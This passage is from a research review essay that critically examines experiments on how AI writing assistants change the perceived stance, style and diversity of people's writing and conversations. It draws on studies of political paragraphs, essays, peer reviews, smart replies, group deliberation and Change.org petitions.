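Röttger and colleagues asked the writers to rate how acceptable they would find each kind of change, from 0 to 100. Writers liked the idea of AI making them clearer (81 on average) but not of AI making their politics seem more extreme (35). Yet most had accepted text that did this. Either they hadn't noticed, or they thought the other improvements were worth it.

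The researchers repeated the experiment with 669 new writers. Some saw a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, some saw a message that AI makes writing clearer and more relevant, and some saw both points combined in one message. Writers who saw a message had to acknowledge it before editing and again before choosing a paragraph. None of the messages reliably changed how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it.

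This matches the failure of warnings about biased autocomplete, and the same caution about sample size applies. With about 160 writers per group and three paragraphs per writer, the margin of error on a difference in preference is at least 6 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, the result makes it unlikely that ignorance was the main reason people accepted the text.

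The researchers then tried to change the assistant itself, with 769 more writers and 2,543 readers. They used only the bullet-point version of the task, where the effect on extremity had been strongest. The unmodified assistant raised perceived extremity by 7.4 points.

The simplest remedy was to add 113 words to the model's instructions, telling it that AI exaggerates people's views, that most writers dislike this, and that it should preserve the writer's stance. The effect fell to 6.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.08). The added instructions may have helped slightly, but most of the exaggeration remained.

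The second remedy, called reranking, produces several drafts and picks the most faithful one. It depends on two reward models, which are programs trained here to predict how readers would rate a text. The researchers trained both on ratings from the main study. One estimates the stance that readers would see in an AI paragraph. The other looks at a writer's bullet points and estimates the stance that readers would have seen in that writer's own paragraph. For each candidate draft, the system calculates

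δ = |candidate's stance − 50| − |writer's stance − 50|

A positive δ means the draft is more extreme than the writer, and a negative δ means it is more moderate. The system multiplies the size of δ by 0.688 if it is positive and by 0.448 if it is negative, because more writers objected to seeming extreme than to seeming moderate. It then chooses the draft with the lowest result.

For example, suppose the writer's predicted stance is 70, which is 20 points from the middle. A draft at 78 has a δ of 8 and a penalty of 5.5. A draft at 61 has a δ of −9 and a penalty of 4.0, so the system ranks it higher even though it is slightly further from the writer's position. Because the formula measures only distance from the middle, a draft at 30, which argues the opposite case equally strongly, would get no penalty. This is probably harmless when the model has the writer's reasons to work from, but the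 formula would be a poor safeguard on its own.

Reranking cut the effect on extremity by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. It worked on average even though the predictions for individuals were fairly inaccurate. The model that read bullet points was off by 9.3 points on average, more than the effect it was meant to correct, so some writers presumably got a draft that fitted them no better.

The share of writers who preferred the AI's paragraph to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The chosen drafts also lost about 27% of the confidence and clarity that AI usually adds. Paragraphs that seem more extreme to readers also tend to seem more confident and clearer. Perceived extremity had a correlation of 0.60 with confidence and 0.52 with clarity, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

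Röttger and colleagues conclude that the trade-off may be hard to avoid and that developers have little incentive to make their assistants more faithful. The point about incentives is persuasive, because a company that adopted reranking would be offering text that fewer people wanted. Whether the trade-off is hard to avoid is less certain. The selection rule scored drafts only on stance, so it could choose a muddled draft over a clear one that was equally faithful. A rule that also rewarded clarity might do better. Confident wording would be harder to preserve, because a writer who sounds surer of an opinion will often seem to hold a stronger one.

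### Trust and persuasion

Readers could also treat a writer differently for seeming more confident and better informed. In June 2026, 802 readers played a trust game. Each received 20 pence and could give any amount of it to the writer of a paragraph, on the understanding that the writer would get triple that amount and could return some, so giving more meant trusting the writer more. On average, readers gave 1.56 pence more to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs than to writers of unassisted ones.

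In a separate experiment, 7,996 readers gave their opinion on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than unassisted paragraphs did.

Both effects were larger where AI had changed readers' impressions more. The researchers had selected the 200 pairs of paragraphs whose human and AI versions differed most in ratings, and the 200 that differed least.

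| | Extra money given to the AI-assisted author | Extra persuasion by the AI-assisted text |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the smallest differences | 0.58 pence | No measurable difference |
| Pairs with the largest differences | 2.49 pence | 2.87 points |

Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that distortion drives the effects, but their measure of distortion averages the change over all 20 scales, including clarity and informativeness, where the changes were among the largest. The pairs that differed most probably include many in which the writer's own paragraph was uninformative or unclear. Readers may have trusted the AI version more because it gave better reasons, not because it misrepresented the writer. Separating these explanations would require pairs in which AI changed the apparent stance but not the quality of the argument.

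### Essays about money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues let people use AI more freely. They paid 100 native English speakers in the United States $8 each to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?". They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and 55 to write on a page with a built-in chatbot, GPT-4o mini, which the second group could use however they liked.

Twelve of those 55 refused to have the chatbot write any of the essay, and another 16 used it lightly, mostly for information or advice. The remaining 27 relied on it heavily, meaning they reported that AI had generated at least 40% of the text. The researchers checked these reports against the chat transcripts.

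A larger model, GPT-4o, then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group, in relative terms. The percentage and the published significance test imply about 19 or 20 neutral essays in each group, which is roughly 43% of the 45 people in the control group and 72% of the 27 heavy users. These counts are reconstructions and could be off by an essay or two. At the control group's rate, the heavy users would have written about 12 neutral essays, so the finding rests on about eight extra essays.

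The bigger problem is that participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Abdulhai and colleagues state on their project page that they conditioned the results on this choice. They sorted people into groups before analysing the essays, which kept them from choosing the cutoff that gave the best result but didn't make the groups comparable. Someone with no firm opinion about money may be more willing to let a chatbot write, and would have written a neutral essay without one.

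Only a comparison of all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't avoids this problem. If the light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group did, about 57% of essays would be neutral with access and 43% without. The margin of error on that 14-point difference is about 20 points, so an experiment of this size could not establish that access to AI made essays more neutral.

Abdulhai and colleagues also write that the AI-generated essays failed to convey people's actual opinions. Their questionnaires asked about writing habits and attitudes to AI, but not whether money brings happiness, so they had no separate record of each person's opinion to compare with the essay. The essays' labels are also uncertain. One control participant argued that money can make people happy if it pays for food, safety or medicine, but not if they use it to cure insecurity. A reader could just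 as reasonably label that essay "neutral" as "for".

Heavy users rated their essays as much less in their own voice and somewhat less creative than the control group rated theirs, but they were just as satisfied with them. This fits with the UK writers who said the AI's paragraph reflected their opinion better than the one they had written themselves. People can recognise that a text doesn't sound like them and still think it makes their point well.

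### Editing essays from before ChatGPT

Abdulhai and colleagues studied what AI does to a finished draft, using 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021. Each student had received comments from an expert and revised the essay themselves. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own. Unlike the essay experiment, this comparison doesn't depend on who chooses to use AI.

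The researchers converted every draft into an embedding and plotted how far each revision moved from the original. The students' revisions were small and went in different directions, while the models' were larger and mostly went the same way, ending in a part of the plot with no human essays. The models also replaced much more of the vocabulary, cut pronouns by 40% to 60% in a general revision, and used more adjectives. The students seldom changed the frequency of any part of speech by more than 5%.

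*Voice Under Revision* (2026) found much the same in personal narratives. After LLMs rewrote them, the narratives had fewer first-person words and contractions, and they were more alike in style. They also shifted from telling events towards reflecting on them in abstract terms.

The most striking claim is that models change the meaning of a text even when asked only to fix its grammar. In one example that supports this well, a student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. When asked to fix the grammar, Claude dropped "perhaps" and reversed the reason, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but still concluded that America was not ready.

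On average, though, requests to fix grammar changed the text little unless the model also had the expert's comments. With one embedding model, the average shift was between 0.010 and 0.013 without comments. With them, it was about three times as large, at 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. The comments included advice on claims, evidence and reasoning, so they gave the models suggestions for changing the argument as well. People who ask a chatbot to fix the grammar of an email usually don't supply such advice, so the shifts without comments are the better guide to ordinary proofreading. Those shifts are small, although an edit can still reverse the meaning of a sentence when the average shift is small.

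The results for "minimal" edits also need careful reading. Abdulhai and colleagues say these edits were limited to necessary corrections, but the prompt asked the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. The models did as asked. Claude's "minimal" edits scored 0.570 on a measure of how much word frequencies change, compared with 0.476 for its general revisions and between 0.2 and 0.3 for most students. This is good evidence that a rewrite replaces a lot of a person's wording, but not that models ignore requests to leave a text alone.

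The researchers think the edits also pushed the essays towards supporting self-driving cars. They give examples but don't report how many essays changed position, and the embedding plots can't show whether the shift happened because embeddings are a poor guide to stance.

### AI-written peer reviews

Reviewers at scientific conferences have more at stake than paid participants. Abdulhai and colleagues looked at reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. ICLR forbids reviewers from generating reviews with AI, and senior colleagues can see who wrote each review. Even so, a detection program called Pangram classified 21% of about 75,000 reviews as AI-generated.

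The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that each had one AI-generated review and one human review, so that differences between papers could not explain the results. The AI-generated reviews averaged 4.43 and the human ones 4.13. The difference is 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 10 where reviewers can choose only even numbers, although the abstract describes it as a full point.

The reasons for the scores differed more. GPT-4o picked out up to three strengths and three weaknesses in each review. Clarity appeared as a strength in about 17% of human reviews and 12% of AI-generated ones, and as a weakness in about 14% of human reviews and 6% of AI-generated ones. AI-generated reviews were more than twice as likely to praise a paper for being reproducible, but few reviews of either kind did so (about 4% of AI-generated reviews and 2% of human ones).

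A model that can process any text easily may be less likely to criticize a paper for being hard to follow. If so, authors would lose criticism that human readers are well placed to give. But reviewers who break the rules to save time may also be more lenient or less attentive than their colleagues, even without AI. The comparison can't rule this out because it is between different reviewers of the same paper. It is also unclear whether the AI changed opinions those reviewers already had or supplied opinions they had not formed.

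### Why one study found extreme views and the other neutral ones

The two experiments differ in almost every way that could affect the result.

| | Röttger and colleagues | Abdulhai and colleagues, essay experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A political proposition to support or oppose | An open question about money and happiness |
| What the model knew of the writer's view | A rating, reasons or a full paragraph | Whatever the participant chose to type |
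| What decided how much the AI wrote | Chance | The participant |
| Who judged the stance | Human readers, from 0 to 100 | GPT-4o, as for, against or neutral |
| Comparison | Two texts by the same person | Texts by different people |

The most important difference between the two studies is probably whether the model had information about the writer's position. In the UK study, it always had some. In the essay experiment, participants could paste in the question without stating a view. One light user asked the chatbot "How does money lead to happiness?" and got the answer that the relationship is "complex and multifaceted", but then argued in their own words that money helps. Anyone who had submitted the chatbot's answer instead would have had a neutral essay, whatever they believed.

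Other evidence suggests that models' answers move towards a person's view once the person has expressed it. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people discussed controversial topics, some of them with a chatbot. Their opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's answers shifted towards theirs, more so when the chatbot was personalized. This makes a neutral text less likely, though following someone's view is different from exaggerating it.

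An example from the editing experiment supports the same conclusion. One student's draft said that both sides made valid points but that the benefits of self-driving cars outweighed the drawbacks. GPT-5 mini's revision dropped the concession and called continued investment "the responsible course". The model was known in the study for neutral essays, but it made the student's opinion firmer because the draft already contained one. The researchers chose this single example for illustration, so it shows only that the two results are compatible.

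The amount of delegation can't explain the conflict by itself. If delegating more of the work made texts neutral, the UK writers whose model saw only a rating or bullet points should have seemed more moderate. Instead, the increase in perceived extremity was largest with bullet points. Delegation seems to give the model's tendencies more influence over the text, and their effect depends on whether the model is given a position.

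The measures also contribute, because a paragraph that moves from 65 to 70 on the readers' scale would be labelled "for" both times. Three labels therefore could not have shown the effect in the UK study. Conversely, an average rise in extremity could hide a minority of paragraphs that moved towards the middle.

GPT-4o may also have mistaken a neutral tone for a neutral stance. Xu, Zhu and colleagues had four models continue and answer social media posts about climate change, and found that the models weakened negative emotions and favoured a neutral, rational style. A calm text can still take a strong position. The UK paragraphs, for example, seemed less angry but more extreme. Phrases such as "I believe" also make a stance easy to identify, so an essay without them might look neutral even if its argument leans one way. Heavy users' essays on money contained half as many pronouns as the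 control group's.

If the main explanation is whether the model is told the writer's view, both effects could occur among users of the same assistant. Suppose two people mildly support a proposal, at 60 out of 100. One tells the assistant so and gets a paragraph that readers place at 64. The other asks only for a few paragraphs on the proposal and gets a balanced summary that readers place at 50, which is neutral. To test this, researchers could repeat the UK experiment but give some models, chosen at random, only the proposition and not the writer's view.

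## Experiments with AI help in live conversation

In most of the experiments so far, people wrote alone, and readers saw the text later, if at all. In a live conversation, the other person can answer, take offence or leave. Unlike essay tasks, experiments on conversation can therefore test whether help with wording changes how people treat each other and who keeps talking to whom. They can also test the main argument for writing aids, which is that the aids bring in people who would otherwise say nothing.

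### Suggested replies and gentler arguments

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, tested "smart replies", the short ready-made answers that messaging apps offer. They paired 438 online workers to discuss a policy issue for about seven minutes, and randomly decided, separately for each person, whether Google's suggestions appeared. People who had the suggestions sent 10.2% more messages per minute.

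The researchers also estimated how using smart replies affects the partner's opinion of the user. Comparing people who used more and fewer smart replies would mislead, because friendly people might both use more of them and be better liked. The researchers instead used the random offer of smart replies as an instrumental variable. Partners could not see who had been offered suggestions, so the offer should have affected their opinions only through the messages they received. Dividing the offer's effect on opinion by its effect on use gives the effect of use. By this estimate, using more smart replies made people seem more cooperative to their partners and made their partners feel closer to them. The method assumes that seeing the suggestions did not change what people typed themselves.

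By contrast, the more people thought their partner was using smart replies, the less cooperative they rated that partner. Their guesses were poor, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use, so someone could seem artificial without having used the tool. This part of the study is correlational, and the link may arise because curt partners seem both unfriendly and machine-like.

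People also seem more likely to suspect each other of using AI when they know it is available. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, put 680 US adults into groups of five for three short online discussions. Some groups had no AI, while others had one of four tools: a chatbot, ideas for opening a conversation, feedback on drafts, or ready-made replies. Participants suspected about 14% of the others of using AI in the groups without it, and between 38% and 44% in the groups with a tool. The review *Human 2.0?* links this kind of distrust more to the belief that the sender has handed over the effort than to AI itself.

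*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a second early experiment, run in October 2022, which paired 1,574 Americans with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3. It interrupted that person's first message of more than four words and then one message in every other turn, however polite the message already was. Unlike the moderation prompts that platforms have tried, it suggested new wording, in three versions: one restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original, and accepted a rephrasing about two-thirds of the time.

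The assistant's suggestions mainly benefited the user's conversation partner. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher on measures such as feeling understood. They also became more willing to respect opponents' right to their views, by 2.5 points overall and by about 6 points in conversations that ran to the full four suggestions. Only 44% of participants got that far, so the larger figure applies to people who were willing to keep talking. People who used the assistant did not rate the conversation higher, but they too became more willing to respect opponents.

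Opinions on gun policy changed no more on either side than they did in unassisted conversations. The biased autocomplete experiments shifted opinions, but those assistants supplied arguments for one side, while the assistant in this experiment mostly rephrased what the writer had already said. Argyle and colleagues found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

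### Who stays with whom

Argyle's participants could leave the chat but could not choose a different partner. Online, people can usually do both, and a tool that improves each conversation might still lead people to seek out those who agree with them. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, tested this in a preregistered experiment in the summer of 2025, with 557 US participants in 60 sessions of 6 to 15 people. Participants first rated their positions on seven controversial topics on a seven-point scale, and the members of each session discussed the topic that divided them most evenly. In each of four rounds, they talked in groups of three or four for three minutes, after which anyone could stay, join another group or start a new one.

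Each session was randomly assigned to one of three conditions. Some sessions had no AI. In the others, GPT-4o suggested a new message to each participant whenever someone in the group posted. With individual assistance, the model had access only to the participant's own position and was instructed to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". With relational assistance, it also had access to the other group members' positions, and was instructed to acknowledge their points and look for common ground while staying true to the participant's view. On immigration, for example, an individual suggestion dismissed "fear-driven narratives", while a relational one put children's safety first but added that supporting migrants can enrich a community.

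To measure how far people sorted themselves by opinion, the researchers used assortativity, the correlation between the positions of people who share a group. Suppose two people are at 1 on the scale and two are at 7. Assortativity is 1 if they pair off with those who agree with them, and −1 if each pair has one person from each side. A score near 0 means opinion has little to do with who talks to whom.

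With relational assistance, assortativity fell by 0.135 over the session, while without AI it stayed level or rose slightly. The trends differed by 0.056 per round (95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.095). With individual assistance, the trend did not differ measurably from the trend without AI. Only 6.4% of participants ever changed their position, and about a third moved after each round in every condition. Relational assistance therefore seems to have changed which groups people joined, not their opinions or how often they moved. The effect is notable for twelve minutes of conversation, but it rests on 20 sessions per condition. The spread of opinion within groups, a more direct measure, rose as expected, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

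It is less clear whether individual assistance drives people apart. The average difference in opinion between groups grew by 0.108 points per round without AI, and by 0.184 points more than that with individual assistance. But the main measure, assortativity, showed no such effect. The model's instructions, to be firm and avoid compromise, were also harsher than an ordinary assistant's. Ordinary assistants may still have a similar but weaker effect, because Röttger and colleagues found that models given only a writer's position made that writer seem more extreme.

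Reminding people to be considerate may not be enough. In May 2026, Huq and colleagues ran 20 more sessions in which 154 participants saw the relational advice on screen but got no suggested messages. Their messages became slightly more positive, but groups sorted by opinion about as much as they had without AI. This comparison is weaker than the others because the sessions took place about ten months later and were not part of the original random assignment. Still, it suggests that people find it easier to accept a considerate sentence than to write one during an argument.

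### More messages, fewer of them self-written

Both kinds of assistance increased the number of messages. The published differences imply roughly these averages per person:

| | No AI | Individual assistance | Relational assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 19 | 26 | 22 |
| Written by the participant | 19 | 14 | 14 |
| Suggested by the AI | 0 | 12 | 8 |

Individual assistance raised the number of messages, which a platform might use to measure participation, by more than a third. But people wrote about a quarter fewer messages themselves, and they sent 96% of the suggestions they accepted unedited. Choosing a suggestion can express a person's view, particularly when the model has information about their position, but the others learn less about that person than they would from a message the person wrote.

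Some participants also used the suggestions much more than others. About 18% of people with individual assistance and 26% with relational assistance never used one, while those who used them most also sent the most messages. The averages don't show whether these heavy users were shy people whom the suggestions helped to join in or talkative people who could now post faster. If they were mostly talkative people, the tool would have mainly helped those who already spoke a lot to say more.

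### Where politeness can hide disagreement

Without AI, people's messages became less positive the further their opinions were from the rest of their group. A sentiment program scored the messages from −1 to 1, and the score fell by 0.028 for each extra point of distance on the seven-point opinion scale. With relational assistance, it fell by only about 0.002. Huq and colleagues see this as a benefit because it helps people keep talking across a disagreement. But it also means that the others could no longer tell from someone's tone how much they disagreed. Some people may have stayed in mixed groups because they had learned to get along, and others because they hadn't noticed how far apart their opinions were. The researchers could tell these cases apart by asking participants to guess each other's positions at the end.

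The gun-law experiment similarly leaves open whether rephrasing weakened the positions people expressed. Argyle and colleagues argue that rephrasing changed the tone of messages but not their content, because the original and rephrased messages covered the same topics in the same proportions. That shows that people still discussed background checks or school safety. It can't show whether they opposed background checks as firmly as before, since a firm objection and a partial concession would both count as messages about background checks.

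People can also feel understood when they haven't been. The assistant could write "I can see you care a lot about this issue" for someone who had barely read their partner's message, and the partner would think the sender had listened. But people who used the assistant also reported more respect for opponents, so the considerate wording was probably at least partly sincere.

Møller and colleagues tested a tool that offered people three ready-made replies each time, one that agreed, one that disagreed and one that was neutral. In a discussion of universal basic income, 51% of the replies people chose agreed, compared with 43% in a discussion of cats and dogs. The researchers interpret this as people avoiding conflict on divisive subjects. That is plausible, but people may also prefer to answer comments they like. Only a comparison with replies people write unaided would show whether the tool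 made open disagreement rarer.

### People who might otherwise say nothing

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part in a discussion for pay, which excludes the people most likely to stay silent. The laboratory studies also often measure how confident participants feel instead of what they do. A direct test would invite people to a discussion, offer help to a random half of them, and count who turns up and speaks. Change.org's drafting tool comes closer to such a test, because nobody had to start a petition.

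In the study by Møller and colleagues, participants with the chatbot or the ready-made replies became more likely to say that AI would encourage them to join online discussions. But only the tool that suggested ways to open a conversation noticeably evened out participation. Participants with that tool also rated others' comments as less informative than the control group did.

Even that measure doesn't count silent people. It is the entropy of the group's comments, which is highest when everyone writes the same number. If p is each person's share of the comments, the score for a group of five is

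−Σ p ln p / ln 5

In a group of five, the entropy score is 1 when everyone writes the same number of comments. If one person writes 60% of the comments and the other four write 10% each, the score is 0.76. If one person writes nothing and the other four write equal amounts, it is 0.86. The group with a silent member scores higher, so a rise in entropy can mean that a quiet person spoke up or only that a dominant one talked less.

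People speaking a second language are likely candidates for AI help, since they may have an opinion but lack the words for it. In *AI-Based Speaking Assistant* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 31 Chinese speakers each worked with two native English speakers to rank equipment for surviving a disaster. In one of two tasks, an AI assistant turned the Chinese speakers' notes, written in Chinese or English, into something to say. Their measured speaking competence did not improve. Some said in interviews that the assistant made their points more logical and detailed. However, typing and reading during the conversation added work and may have made them more anxious.

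A simpler tool did better in *Alleviating Linguistic and Interactional Anxiety of Non-Native Speakers in Multilingual Communication* (Qin, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which gave 25 Chinese speakers live translation while they worked with a native English speaker. The partner saw a message asking for patience and could send an encouraging emoji. On a seven-point scale, the Chinese speakers' confidence rose from 4.54 to 5.64. Their anxiety about the conversation fell from 5.00 to 4.33, which could be chance, although the fall was clear among the six who rated their own English below average. Participants knew when they had the tool as they gave these ratings. The task also required them to speak, describing a picture while the partner rearranged the pieces, so the experiment could not show whether translation brings people into a discussion.

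People may know what they want to say but fear the consequences of saying it. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) set up this situation with 96 Korean participants in groups of four. In each group, three "seniors" could award a bonus to the fourth member, a "junior" whose briefing favoured a riskier choice. Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI raised its own objections to the majority view. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know the junior could do this.

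Juniors felt less safe speaking up with the private channel, although it was meant to make dissent safer. They rated their safety 3.17 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.25 for juniors without AI. They could see seniors ignoring opinions that seemed to come from the AI but were really theirs. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Lee and colleagues report that the channel increased juniors' participation, but the evidence is weak. Only 12 juniors had the channel, and they sent no more messages than before. They typed about 709 characters instead of 578, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

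Juniors were happier when the AI only made objections of its own. They rated the process 4.92 out of 7, compared with 3.79 without AI, and one said it helped not to be the only person who stood out. Juniors in an earlier experiment, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), made similar comments. These comments fit the spiral of silence, in which people keep quiet because they believe they are alone in their view. But the AI's objections did not lead juniors to write more, and across the whole experiment the groups chose what the seniors wanted in about 80% of decisions.

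## Published text and pooled experiments: are writers becoming more alike?

The clearest evidence on published text comes from Change.org, where a delayed launch in Australia created something close to an experiment. For eleven weeks in late 2023, petition writers in the United States, Great Britain and Canada had the site's AI drafting tool, but those in Australia did not. As far as Corpus and colleagues know, Change.org delayed the Australian launch for internal, logistical reasons, not because petitions there were already changing in some unusual way.

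### Eleven weeks on Change.org

The researchers' difference-in-differences analysis treats each country's figure for a given week as a sum:

weekly figure = the country's usual level + that week's shift in all countries + effect of the tool + error

The first term accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as a national habit of writing longer petitions, and the second accounts for anything that affects every country at once, such as a war in the news. Corpus and colleagues compared the eleven weeks with the 65 weeks before April 2023. They left out the six months in between, when Change.org was testing versions of the tool on an unknown share of users.

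Before Change.org launched its tool, fewer than 1% of petition titles in each country contained the verb "implement". Afterwards, 4% to 5% did. The share jumped in October in the three countries that got the tool then, and around December in Australia. Because the timing followed the launch schedule, a change in public taste is an unlikely explanation.

Australians could still use ChatGPT on their own. By the last of the eleven weeks, the researchers' detection program classified 68% of petitions in countries with the built-in tool and 28% of those in Australia as AI-generated. Some of these were false positives, since the program had also flagged about 9% of petitions in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The study therefore measures the effect of adding a built-in tool where some people already use AI, which is probably smaller than the full difference between writing with AI and without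 it.

| Measure | Before the tool | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words |
| Median reading level | US school grade 8 | +1.5 grades |
| Variety of words within a petition (0 to 1) | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| Average similarity between petitions | 0.240 | +0.056 |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 percentage points |
| Petitions with at least ten signatures | 39% | −5.3 percentage points |

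Each petition used a more varied vocabulary, yet the petitions became more like one another. Their average similarity rose by 0.056 (95% confidence interval 0.049 to 0.063), which is 23% of the starting value. This rise understates how alike the AI drafts were, because the average includes pairs in which one or both writers worked unaided. If the tool produced 60% of petitions, for example, only 36% of pairs would consist of two AI drafts. If only those pairs became more alike, their similarity would have to rise by about 0.16 to raise the overall average by 0.056.

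The tool did not win petitions more support, but there isn't enough evidence to conclude that it reduced support. The fall in comments could easily be due to chance. The fall in signatures is statistically significant when the researchers group errors by month but not when they group them by country, and it disappears in an analysis that adjusts for other features of the petitions.

This is surprising, because the petitions seemed better. Fourteen graduate students rated a sample of 417 on a five-point scale. Average writing quality rose from 2.73 before the tool to 3.43 after it, and average persuasiveness rose from 2.46 to 3.12. But persuasiveness became a weaker predictor of success. Each extra point multiplied the odds of getting a comment by about 2.4 before the tool and about 1.2 after it. Perhaps a polished petition had been a sign of a committed author until anybody could produce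 one in minutes. Corpus and colleagues also suggest that readers may suspect AI, or that people feel less attached to a petition they didn't write and share it less. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The tool might instead have attracted weaker writers, which would hide any benefit to individuals. To check, the researchers followed 4,611 people who wrote two petitions at least six months apart. Those who gained access in between wrote second petitions about 39% longer than their first, compared with 6% longer for those who never had it. The change in style therefore does not come from a change in who was writing. The effect on support is less clear. Second petitions drew less support than first ones in every group, and the extra decline among people who gained access could easily be due to chance.

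The number of people writing petitions did not rise either. Corpus and colleagues could not use Australia alone for this comparison, because participation had followed different trends before the launch. They instead trained a forecasting model on the earlier data and found 354 fewer petition writers than it predicted, with a plausible range from 2,167 fewer to 1,263 more. This is weak evidence against the hope that AI helps quiet people speak up, because Change.org did not advertise the tool on its home page at the time. People discovered it only after they had started a petition, so it could not have attracted anyone who had never thought of starting one, though it could have helped someone who was about to give up halfway.

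### Did the causes narrow, or only the wording?

Average similarity between petitions can rise because people ask for the same things or because they ask for different things in the same way. To separate these causes, the researchers had a language model reduce each petition to a one-sentence claim, grouped the claims by meaning, and merged the groups into 13 topics, such as criminal justice, education and pop culture. The mix of topics hardly changed. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (one determines the other), was 0.064 for topic and time period. The share of petitions about government and public safety also did not shift in the countries with access.

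This is decent evidence that the tool did not push people from one broad subject to another, but we can learn little from it about variety within a subject. A request for a crossing outside a particular school and a request for safer streets in general would both count as community planning. If the tool turned many requests of the first kind into requests of the second, the range of causes would narrow while the topic mix stayed the same.

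Petition titles seem to have become slightly vaguer. The median score for how concrete their words are fell from 3.63 to 3.50. In an invented example, "Save the oak on Mill Lane" might become "Protect our community's green spaces". The figures compare titles before and after the tool's introduction in all four countries, so other trends may have contributed to the drop. The researchers suspect that people gave the tool too little detail to work with. A petition with a vague title can still be specific in its text.

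The length problem that Liu and Shu identified also applies to the Change.org data, because the tool lengthened the typical petition by half. But petitions about government were already long, and access to the tool did not lengthen them significantly. Corpus and colleagues repeated their analysis of style and support on these petitions but did not report how similar they were to one another. If similarity rose among them too, length could not be the main reason.

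They could also measure the average similarity of the one-sentence claims. Because the same model wrote all the claims at about the same length, a rise would suggest that the demands themselves had converged. The evidence so far indicates that the wording converged and the broad subjects did not, but nobody knows yet whether the particular demands did.

### Stories, news and abstracts since 2018

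Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for convergence in a much wider range of writing in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. The work covers more than 880,000 texts, most of which belong to a study of trends over time. Its best-known result, that AI rewriting cut the variance of writing complexity by 21% to 50%, comes from a separate experiment in which models rewrote 2,000 texts.

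Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Complexity here is the average of five measures, including how many different words a text uses and how far apart grammatically linked words are. Lower variance means that texts are more alike in complexity, but not necessarily simpler. The averages of these measures rose after ChatGPT's release.

To study trends over time, the researchers collected about 318,000 stories from a creative writing forum on Reddit, 380,000 articles from the local news site Patch, and 80,000 abstracts of computer science papers. They calculated monthly variance from January 2018 and checked whether the trend changed when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In all three collections, variance fell faster after that date than the earlier trend would predict.

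The timing differed between sources. Variance among the abstracts had been falling for years before ChatGPT's launch. Only Patch showed a sudden drop at the launch, but few local reporters can have been using ChatGPT in its first weeks, so something else may have changed at Patch around then.

The researchers also used a detection program to estimate the share of texts each month that were AI-written, then tested whether this share helped predict later variance. It did for Reddit and the abstracts but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the model uses the previous 20 months of both the AI-written share and the variance. It therefore estimates 41 coefficients from about 62 usable months, and a model that flexible can fit noise. The result for the abstracts is more credible because that model needed only five months of history.

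None of the three collections has a comparison group like Australia, which was similar but got the technology later. The trends are consistent with AI making writing more alike, but other changes since 2022 could have contributed, including changes in who posts and in what moderators or editors accept.

It is also hard to know how large a trend to expect, because only some people use AI. *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by late 2024 language models had written or substantially changed about 18% of the text in US consumers' financial complaints, 24% in company press releases on one distribution service, and 14% in United Nations press releases. Measured growth slowed after 2023, though that may be because newer models are harder to detect. The shares are probably higher today.

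Suppose 20% of texts involve AI, the variance of unassisted texts is 1, and AI cuts the variance among its users' texts by 30%. If it leaves average complexity unchanged, the overall variance falls by only 6%. If it also raises complexity by one standard deviation, the texts form two clusters, and the distance between the clusters adds to the variance:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 1² = 1.10

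The overall variance is now 10% higher, even though AI users have become more alike. So partial adoption can hide homogenization or make it look like growing diversity. Homogenization might appear in the whole collection only once most people use the tools.

### What happens to a text when a model rewrites it

The rewriting experiment avoids these problems because it compares texts with edited versions of themselves. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT and had three models rewrite them. The requests were neutral, such as "Rephrase the following text". The changes in variance for two of the requests were as follows:

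| Model and request | Research abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro, improve syntax and grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, improve syntax and grammar | −21% | −25% |
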